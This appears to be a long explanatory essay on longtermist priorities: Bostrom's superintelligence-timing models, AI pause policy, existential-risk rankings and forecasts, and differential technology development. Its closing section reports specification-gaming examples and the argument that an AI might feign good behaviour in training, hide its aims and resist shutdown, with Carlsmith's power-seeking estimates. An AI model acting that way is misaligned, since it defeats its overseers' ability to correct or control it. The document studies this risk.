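1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. With very advanced technology, the energy of one star could power about 10⁴² computer operations per second.
3. Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so one star could support 10²⁵ minds.
4. All the stars together could support 10³⁸ minds. If each life lasts a century, a century's delay costs 10³⁸ lives.
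5. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay costs about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

Without digital minds, he assumes ten billion people around each star. Each second of delay then costs more than ten trillion lives.

On these figures, bringing space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity could. The calculation assumes that the stars stop being usable at a fixed date, so settling later leaves less time to use them. It is an extreme case of Ord's point that speeding up progress adds value if the end date stays the same.

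But humanity might also never settle space at all. Suppose the stars stay usable for a billion years, and that humanity has a probability p of surviving to settle them after a delay of D years. Measured in years of full settlement, the expected value of the future is:

p × (1,000,000,000 − D)

Raising the probability of survival from 80% to 81% adds 10 million expected years. A delay would have to last about 12 million years to cancel that gain. The delay would have to be longer if survival were less likely, and it is never below 10 million years. This is why Bostrom writes that one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

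The delays anyone could realistically cause are much shorter. A ten-year delay would lose at most ten years of settlement, so it is worth accepting if it lowers existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom therefore argues that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who hold the total view.

This result holds only if the future is long. In Thorstad's pessimistic case, where existential risk stays at 20% per century, reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of only about five years. A discount rate of 1% a year reduces the figure to about one year. Safety may still deserve priority in these cases, but the loss from delay is no longer negligible.

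### If only existing people count

Bostrom assumes the total view in his argument, but he also asked what follows if only existing people matter. If none of them will live to see space settled, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. For the six billion people alive in 2003, that came to 240 billion years, a loss he compared to those from poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would then be very important, but it would not automatically be the top priority.

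The answer changes again if people alive today might live long enough to benefit, perhaps because new technology stops ageing. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. On this view, neither safety nor speed always takes priority, because greater safety would protect these people from a catastrophe, while faster progress would make them less likely to die of old age before the technology arrives.

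*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) works out the trade-off for AI, considering only existing people. It leaves for future work the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might ever live. Because about 170,000 people die every day, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if:

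(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%. At that level, people would face a 97% chance of immediate death and a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years, an average of about 40 years.

The general condition is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life became both longer and twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6%. But if superintelligence added only 20 years of life without improving its quality, the threshold would be 33%. The tolerance for extreme risk therefore comes mostly from the assumed 1,400 years. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that Bostrom offers no clinical evidence for such lifespans. He said in a November 2026 interview, however,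 that the estimate might be conservative.

### How long to wait

Developers could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a constant rate r, while people keep dying at the rate m₀. The best delay in years is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. Otherwise, it is best to wait until another year of ordinary deaths would reduce life expectancy by as much as another year of safety work would raise it. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so that r is about 0.105. With m₀ at 0.025 and m₁ at 0.0007, the best delay is about eight months, and the launch would still carry a risk of nearly 19%.

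| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

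(The paper prints 14.3 years instead of 31 for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, an error noticed by a commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.)

The longest delays make sense when the risk starts high and safety work reduces it slowly but steadily. Waiting achieves little if safety work is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if the work is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small.

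The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population per year. At that rate, the formula gives a delay of about 11 years for the 20% case, rather than eight months. People alive today will die at a faster rate as they age, so the best delay is somewhat shorter than 11 years, but still years long.

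Bostrom also adjusts the model for how people value their future. The table shows the best delay when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Assumptions | 20% initial risk | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% yearly discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life becomes twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
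| Both of these, with some aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favours waiting because most of a 1,400-year life lies in the distant future. At 3% a year, such a life is worth about 33 undiscounted years, compared with 18 for a 40-year life. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, discounting lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%.

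If life would be better after the launch, that favours launching sooner, but only up to a point, because a failed launch would destroy the chance of that life. Even if life became infinitely better, people in the 10% case should launch immediately only if the risk were below about 34%.

In a more detailed model, the risk falls fastest just after developers build a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then study the system itself. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes risk at 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. About half of the original risk is gone after 1.3 years. If AGI is available now and the initial risk is 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If AGI is ten years away by default and safety improves by 5% a year until then, the best strategy is what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing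 AGI as fast as possible and then pausing for the same 1.3 years.

The recommendation depends heavily on the assumed burst of safety progress, which nobody has measured. Safety tests could help by letting developers launch sooner when a system passes and wait longer when it fails, but only if the people in charge act on the results.

The best launch date also varies between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live through a long delay, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually shorten the delay. The main exception he discusses is the view that living far beyond 70 adds little value, which would favour the young and a longer wait. He rejects this view, arguing that old age seems less valuable mainly because of poor health.

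### Criticisms and Bostrom's replies

Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mainly object that it leaves out future generations. Even slight concern for future people can greatly change the recommended delay. One commenter asked what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who might live later. In the 20% case, the best delay rises from eight months to 11 years and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%, while people still expect to live for about another thousand years.

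Bostrom replied that the implications of the person-affecting view are worth studying separately because it could form part of a more plausible view. He does not claim that it is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He argued that governments act more as if they cared about present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever exist. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

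Counting years of healthy life also leaves out much of what existing people want. Many want their children to live happily, or want humanity to continue after them. Bostrom argues in his paper that concern for elderly parents, who can't wait, may roughly balance concern for children, who have time to wait. In the discussion, he accepted that a wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis.

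Other commenters worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Including these would lower the acceptable risk, since a failed launch could be worse for people than losing the 40 years they have left. Some also suggested extending life in other ways. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a slower approach to AI, but said progress in that field had been slow so far.

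Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Under the 97% test, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of humanity would therefore be acceptable if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Most people would reject that on grounds of fairness or rights, which are not part of the calculation.

Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* argues that a solid majority of the world's population should consent to the risk before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. In the online discussion, Bostrom replied that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it does not answer Haggstrom's worry that policymakers will treat the results as advice. Bostrom conceded to another critic that people might cite his paper loosely to support acceleration.

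### Models of economic growth and risk

Several economic models address the same trade-off, mostly from an impersonal perspective. Bostrom traces one line of work to a 2007 paper by Robert Hall and Charles Jones. As societies get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on staying alive, because extra consumption adds less to people's wellbeing while extra years of life remain valuable. In a 2016 paper, Jones argued that this can make it best to restrain growth or direct more innovation towards safety.

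In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model of existential risk, the time of perils is a period when humanity is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection from the weapons it can build. Faster growth can shorten this period and improve the chance of long-run survival, even if it raises the risk in the near term.

Suppose humanity faces a 0.2% risk of extinction each year for 100 years. It then has an 82% chance of surviving the period. If faster growth halves the period but raises the yearly risk to 0.3%, the chance of survival rises to 86%. If the yearly risk instead rises to 0.5%, the chance falls to 78%. In this example, faster growth helps only if it less than doubles the yearly risk.

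Jones (2024) models how long a utilitarian planner should run an AI system that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends strongly on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. If it falls quickly, the planner has less reason to risk people's lives for more growth. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner can accept a much higher total risk, because people then gain longer lives as well as higher incomes.

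In Aschenbrenner's model, growth eventually pays for enough safety to end the danger, whereas in Jones's the risk continues for as long as the AI runs, so growth does not make the AI safer. Aschenbrenner's mechanism also takes time, and superintelligence could arrive before societies become much richer.

A 2021 model by Binder compares the one-off risk of launching superintelligence with the other existential risks humanity faces while waiting. Waiting remains worthwhile as long as each year of it raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the other risks lower the chance of survival. This resembles Bostrom's timing rule but uses existential risk in place of ordinary deaths, which matters because ordinary deaths are far more common.

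### What follows for a pause in AI development

The table again assumes an initial AI risk of 20%, which safety work reduces by 10% a year, including during a pause. It uses Bostrom's formula for the cases that count existing people and Binder's rule for those on the total view. It also includes the commenter's result for people who would make a small sacrifice.

| Premises | Best delay |
|---|---|
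| Only existing people count, and they could live 1,400 years | 8 months |
| The same, with a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years |
| Only existing people count, and they gain only 20 years | 11 years |
| Existing people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations | 11 years |
| Total view, with other existential risks of 0.1% a year | 29 years |
| Total view, with other existential risks of 0.01% a year | 51 years |

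On the total view, delay itself loses almost none of the future's value if the future is long. The main drawbacks of a pause are the other dangers humanity faces during it and the chance that it goes wrong. If the AI risk is 20% and other risks are 0.1% a year, a ten-year pause must lower the AI risk by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. A permanent ban could itself be a catastrophe if humanity needs superintelligence to achieve most of what it could. If a pause had a 5% chance of becoming permanent and thereby losing nearly all of the future's value, it would have to cut the AI risk from 20% to below 16%.

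For people who care only about those alive today and expect superintelligence to cure ageing, a short pause late in development usually makes more sense than a long one now. But this depends on how dangerous AI is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard disaster as almost certain, call for a global ban on advanced AI development. If the risk is 99%, the best wait even in Bostrom's basic model is 16 years when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, 36 years when it removes 1%, and forever when it removes none. Their disagreement with him could therefore be about the level of risk rather than whose lives count.

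The effects of a pause would also depend on how it worked. A pause could drive research into secret or military programmes, or lead governments to build an oppressive system of enforcement. If hardware kept improving, AI might advance suddenly and dangerously once the pause ended. Bostrom lists these and many other ways a pause could backfire, but he does not estimate how likely they are, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

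Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead on extra safety work, because the pause would end when a competitor caught up. But current leads are only a few months, far too short for most of the delays in the table. Government moratoriums and international bans could last longer, but they carry a greater risk of becoming permanent. He also suggests a more limited agreement for the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

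## How transformative technologies are ranked

An agreement to suspend AI training runs deals with only one technology. Anyone with a limited budget also has to decide how much to spend on AI rather than on pandemics, nuclear weapons or machines that do not exist yet. In principle, that takes six estimates for each technology:

1. the chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe
2. the share of the future's value that the catastrophe would destroy
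3. how long the loss would last
4. how far extra effort would lower the risk
5. how much effort people already put into lowering it
6. how the technology changes other risks.

Multiplying the first three gives the expected loss. Suppose humanity has a million years ahead of it. A technology with a 2% chance of causing extinction has an expected loss of 2% of the future. Another technology has a 20% chance of causing a collapse that wipes out all value for 1,000 years, after which civilisation fully recovers. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.02% of the future, which is a hundredth as much even though the collapse is ten times as likely as the extinction.

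### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The largest risk is not always the best one to work on, because it may be hopeless or already have plenty of funding. Effective altruists therefore compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. In the version that 80,000 Hours uses, these are three ratios, and their product is the good that an extra dollar does:

(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra dollars)

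The middle terms cancel, so the formula is true by definition. It helps because people often find the three ratios easier to estimate than the product.

Suppose AI carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and nuclear weapons a 0.1% risk. The world spends $100 million a year on reducing each, and doubling that spending would remove a tenth of either risk. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase. Spending it on AI lowers the risk by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, or 0.01 percentage points. Spending it on nuclear weapons lowers the risk by a hundredth of that amount. The two options would be equally good if the world spent only $1 million a year on nuclear risk.

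Funding does change, though rarely by that much. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk, Ord reports that the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding work on nuclear arms reduction after supplying about 45% of the field's money. A new donation is now about 1.8 times as large relative to the remaining funding, so on this formula it does about 1.8 times as much good.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill uses a different formula to assess lasting changes, multiplying their significance, persistence and contingency. Significance is how much better or worse the change makes the world while it lasts, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is how much it depends on our action. Suppose a treaty makes each year 2 units better and lasts 500 years, but governments would have signed a similar one 50 years later anyway. Only 50 of the 500 years depend on us, so contingency is 0.1 and the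 treaty is worth 2 × 500 × 0.1 = 100 units.

New technologies often have low contingency, because if one team doesn't invent something, another usually will. Bringing an invention forward by five years then matters for only five years, unless something irreversible happens in the meantime. Because of that exception, longtermists care about the order in which technologies arrive.

### Ord's estimates

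In his 2020 book, Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, would cause an existential catastrophe over the next century. He put the chance at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. In 2024 he gave no new numbers, but thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear overall direction.

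The climate risk fell partly because the world is no longer heading for the highest emissions scenario. Scientists had also narrowed the range of likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Nuclear risk rose with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. Ord had originally rated it low because nobody knew of a scientific mechanism by which existing arsenals could cause extinction, and larger arsenals would weaken that reason.

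Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. If AI is a third as dangerous as he thinks and engineered pandemics are three times as dangerous, their risk estimates swap exactly. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds even a factor of three surprisingly precise for such a topic. The post also points out that it is unclear whether "unaligned AI" includes systems that faithfully serve a dictator.

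### The Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates from many more people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and could then revise them. The organisers paid for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, the long-range questions instead rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

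According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The questions defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to change either group's forecasts.

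The table compares these forecasts with Ord's figures and the survey at the 2008 Oxford conference. The experts in the last row specialise in the technology concerned. Most of the figures for pathogens include natural pathogens.

| Source | AI | Pathogens | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
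| Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.8% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.012% | 0.074% |
| Experts, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1.01% | 0.55% |

AI ranks first in every row except the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe, where nuclear weapons lead. The estimates disagree much more about what ranks second. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, whereas the superforecasters think nuclear war is six times as likely as pathogens to cause extinction. They disagree about the relative danger of the two by a factor of about 200. Part of the gap may arise because Ord counts every existential catastrophe, not only extinction.

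The superforecasters rank the risks differently for catastrophe and extinction because they expect most nuclear catastrophes to leave survivors. Dividing their extinction figures by their catastrophe figures suggests that about 1 nuclear catastrophe in 54 would cause extinction, compared with 1 in 6 for AI and 1 in 150 for pathogens. These ratios are rough because they compare medians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, participants note that a war between great powers would probably spare the Arctic tundra and remote Pacific islands. They disagree most about nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests.

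The experts ranked pathogens second, but that ranking depends on seven biorisk experts, half of those who started. In summarising these results, Williams writes that every group considered pathogens the least likely of the three to cause extinction, which is hard to reconcile with the figures in the last row. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts may therefore have been more worried than others in their fields.

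Hadshar, who summarised the AI results, reports that both groups of participants gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000. But when asked to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk in their final answers. They may have favoured AI for the extra $10,000 because they thought it was more neglected. On their extinction figures, AI is only about five times as dangerous as nuclear weapons, compared with 100 times on Ord's, so a modest difference in tractability or existing funding could reverse the priority.

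### Newer forecasts

The ranking also depends on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts in May and June 2026 about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by then. AI's median share of all catastrophic risk was about 30% in the slow case and 67% in the rapid one.

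Some respondents thought AI was becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. This makes it harder to list risks separately. If terrorists use an AI system to design a virus, the deaths could count under either AI or pathogens, and either AI safeguards or vaccines might have prevented them.

### Continuing risks and one-off risks

Rendall's contrast between nuclear war and the arrival of superintelligence matches Bostrom's distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014) between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, accumulates over time, while a step risk arises once, however long people wait before taking the step.

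An estimate for a single century does not show this difference. If nuclear war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe each century, the cumulative risk would take about 10,500 years to reach the 10% that Ord gives for AI. If nuclear war were the only other danger, delaying AI for centuries to make it safer would add very little existential risk. The cumulative risk from engineered pandemics, at 1 in 30 per century, would reach 10% in about three centuries.

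*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence by a year might lower the total risk, but delaying it for hundreds of years probably would not. During a long delay, someone might develop another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, and safety research would probably bring smaller gains each year.

The next table applies these distinctions to seven technologies. Atomically precise manufacturing, an advanced form of nanotechnology, would build objects by controlling where individual atoms and molecules go. Geoengineering here means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight.

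| Technology | Possible lasting harm | When the risk arises | Effect on other risks | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Takeover by AI systems or by the people who control them | Mostly in a transition | Could make weapons easier to build, or help control other dangers | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pathogens | Extinction or a collapse without recovery | As long as people can make them | Related research can also improve vaccines | 1 in 30 |
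| Nuclear weapons | Collapse after war and nuclear winter | As long as arsenals exist | Make conflict over other technologies more dangerous | 1 in 1,000 |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Cheap new weapons or machines that copy themselves | In a transition and afterwards | Could produce defences as well as weapons | Part of a 1 in 50 group |
| Geoengineering | Disrupted climate, or sudden warming if it stops | As long as it runs | Lowers climate risk, but could cause conflict | No separate figure |
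| Space settlement | A bad division of territory becomes permanent | When groups first claim resources | Protects against disasters confined to one planet | No separate figure |
| Life extension | Rulers keep power for longer | As long as rulers can use it | Probably small | No separate figure |

Atomically precise manufacturing has fallen furthest in the rankings. At the 2008 conference, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from nanotechnology weapons was 5%, the same as for superintelligence. Ord gave a combined risk of 1 in 50 to a category that includes nanotechnology, dystopian regimes, aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments. The change is probably due more to slow progress in the field than to evidence that such weapons would be harmless.

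Risk estimates are a poor way to judge life extension and space settlement. Life extension mainly benefits people alive today, which is why it matters so much in Bostrom's timing model and so little in this ranking. Space settlement could permanently change how good the future is, even if no catastrophe occurs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats a race to claim resources in space as one of the main challenges that advanced AI would bring. Someone who follows Maxipok would therefore rank space settlement lower than someone who also values trajectory changes.

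### Differential technological development

Trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive is an old idea. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes the Mohists of ancient China, who hoped to make conquest impractical by teaching besieged cities to defend themselves. Bostrom named the modern strategy differential technological development in 2002 and applied it to AI in 2014. It aims to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

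The strategy appeals most to people who doubt that bans can last forever. Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible, unless research effectively stops. Even if he is right, people can influence what they have ready when a dangerous capability arrives.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the strategy into a principle for funders and governments. They distinguish three kinds of protective technology:

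- **Safety technologies** change the dangerous technology itself. Since the 1960s, for example, many nuclear weapons have had electronic locks that need a code.
- **Defensive technologies** reduce the harm without changing its source, as a vaccine does against a virus.
- **Substitutes** provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the idea and suggests that it could guide research funding, regulation and philanthropy.

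Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related programme in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He argued for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as better cybersecurity and protection against airborne disease, and called this "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He also wanted defences that do not concentrate power, because a company or government strong enough to protect everyone could become a threat itself. His programme puts more weight than Bostrom's on who controls the protection.

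### A protective technology that arrives first

Suppose a future technology carries a one-off 10% risk of existential catastrophe, which falls to 4% if a protective technology is ready first. Without further funding, there is a 30% chance that the protection arrives in time, so the overall risk is:

0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.2%

If a funding programme raises the chance of arriving in time to 50%, the risk becomes:

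0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 10% = 7%

The programme lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points without preventing anyone from building the dangerous technology. Delaying that technology would be just as useful if it produced the same 50% chance.

Protection that arrives a day after a one-off transition achieves nothing, but late protection still helps against a continuing risk. If the risk is 10% per century without protection and 4% with it, getting the protection ten years earlier lowers the total risk by about 0.6 percentage points, whenever those ten years fall.

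The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports 46 experts' estimates of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if the AI models were also protected against misuse and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory. Introducing these safeguards two years after AI gained the capability would add about 1.7 percentage points to the chance of such an epidemic.

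There may be less time to put the safeguards in place than the experts assumed. Most of the experts did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so in 2025.

Slowing the spread of a technology can also give people more time to make it safe. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model in which protective measures can make a harmful technology safe, but may do so more slowly once it is widely used. In that case, limiting the technology lets people learn whether it is harmful while its use is still limited, and gives them longer to deal with the harm.

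### Whether AI should come before other dangerous technologies

Sandberg describes an argument for developing safe superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, so that it can serve as the protective technology. Suppose AI has a 10% one-off risk and nanotechnology 5%. If AI comes first and removes the second risk completely, the total is 10%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total is:

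1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 14.5%

But AI that arrives later may also be safer. If the extra time cut the AI risk below about 5.3%, it would be better for nanotechnology to come first. The argument also assumes that superintelligence could control every danger from nanotechnology, and Sandberg warns that even a superintelligence may be unable to control some risks.

### Technologies with both protective and harmful uses

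A protective technology may create dangers of its own. In the earlier example, the protection is worth having only if its own risk of catastrophe is below 6.25%. At that level, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9375 × 0.96 = 0.9, the same as without the protection. Research can also spread dangerous knowledge. If a research programme has a one-in-five chance of doing so instead of providing protection, it does more harm than good if the spread of that knowledge would raise the risk to more than 34%.

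Biologists sometimes make viruses more transmissible to prepare for natural outbreaks. Ord considers this work one of the most worrying sources of extreme pandemics, because viruses escape from laboratories more often than people realise. He is much more enthusiastic about sequencing all the genetic material in waste water, which could reveal a new pathogen before anyone has symptoms, and about cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light. Both would help against many diseases, natural or engineered, and would be of little use to an attacker.

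Inventors often misjudge the effects of their own work. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's research on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers later used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, as it does with a nuclear bomb, or when the technology improves gradually. General-purpose technologies such as AI are the hardest to judge.

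### How far anyone can steer the order

Sandberg's survey of past bans found none that was completely effective. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, few people want it and one authority can enforce the rules. Governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. US controls on the export of strong encryption failed in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code. Advanced AI resembles both cases. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres, but the incentives to build them are very strong, and a finished model is easy to copy.

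Speeding up protective technologies needs less agreement than holding back dangerous ones, because a single funder can be enough. Suppose that laboratories and foundations each decide independently. If ten laboratories each have a 5% chance of releasing something dangerous by mistake, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. If ten foundations each have a 20% chance of funding a useful defence, there is an 89% chance that at least one will.

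Solar power is the best example of success. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. But governments and companies supported the industry for decades, and it already had a working product to improve. Funding may not have the same effect on a defence that still needs a scientific breakthrough.

AI could also leave less time to steer technological development. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. If all research sped up tenfold, a defence that would have arrived 20 years before a weapon would arrive only two years before it. They also expect AI to speed up reasoning and simulation more than slow experiments. Vaccine development, which needs clinical trials, could therefore fall behind the design of new pathogens.

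### How much the estimates can support

The risk estimates behind the rankings depend on how people make them. For nuclear war, some tournament participants started from zero past catastrophes, while others counted one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. One team found that such choices could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. An institute employee thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, but the organisers had not tested this.

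Past accuracy does not show whose forecasts to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose answers were known by 2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress. Experts gave an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters a 2.3% chance, to the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But participants' accuracy on the short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the long-range risks.

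Rankings can be more reliable than the numbers behind them, because some errors cancel out. People who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others, so part of the disagreement is about how dangerous the world is in general. The experts' extinction estimates were seven or eight times the superforecasters' for both AI and nuclear weapons, so both groups consider AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. For a funder choosing between the two, that ratio matters more than the probabilities themselves. Tractability could still reverse the choice, and neither group estimated how much an extra dollar would reduce either risk.

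## Why advanced AI is usually ranked first

Longtermists give several reasons for ranking advanced AI first, some much better supported than others. They argue that AI is more likely than other threats to cause extinction, that it could do permanent damage without killing everyone, that it could raise or lower most other risks, that it may arrive soon, and that too few people work on making it safe.

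### Losing control of AI systems

Developers train an AI system by scoring what it does and adjusting it to score higher. It may then score well in ways they never intended. Shulman and Thornley give several examples in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*. One system avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. Another learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the system kept heading right, which showed that it had become skilled at pursuing the wrong goal.

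These failures did little harm, because people could switch the systems off or retrain them. A more capable system might work out that being switched off would stop it from achieving its goal. It would then have a reason to behave well in training and hide its real aim until AI systems were strong enough to resist. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales develop this argument in "Deceit and Power", a chapter of the 2025 Oxford volume on longtermism.

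In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the danger into six steps. He gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had already happened. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform people in important domains (65%).
2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do so but still look attractive to use (40%).
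4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. They will go on to disempower humanity permanently (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%. Fairly ordinary disagreements change the total a great deal, and no record of past cases can settle them. Someone who puts the third step at 10% gets a total of 1.3%, while someone who puts the third and fifth steps at 60% gets nearly 12%.

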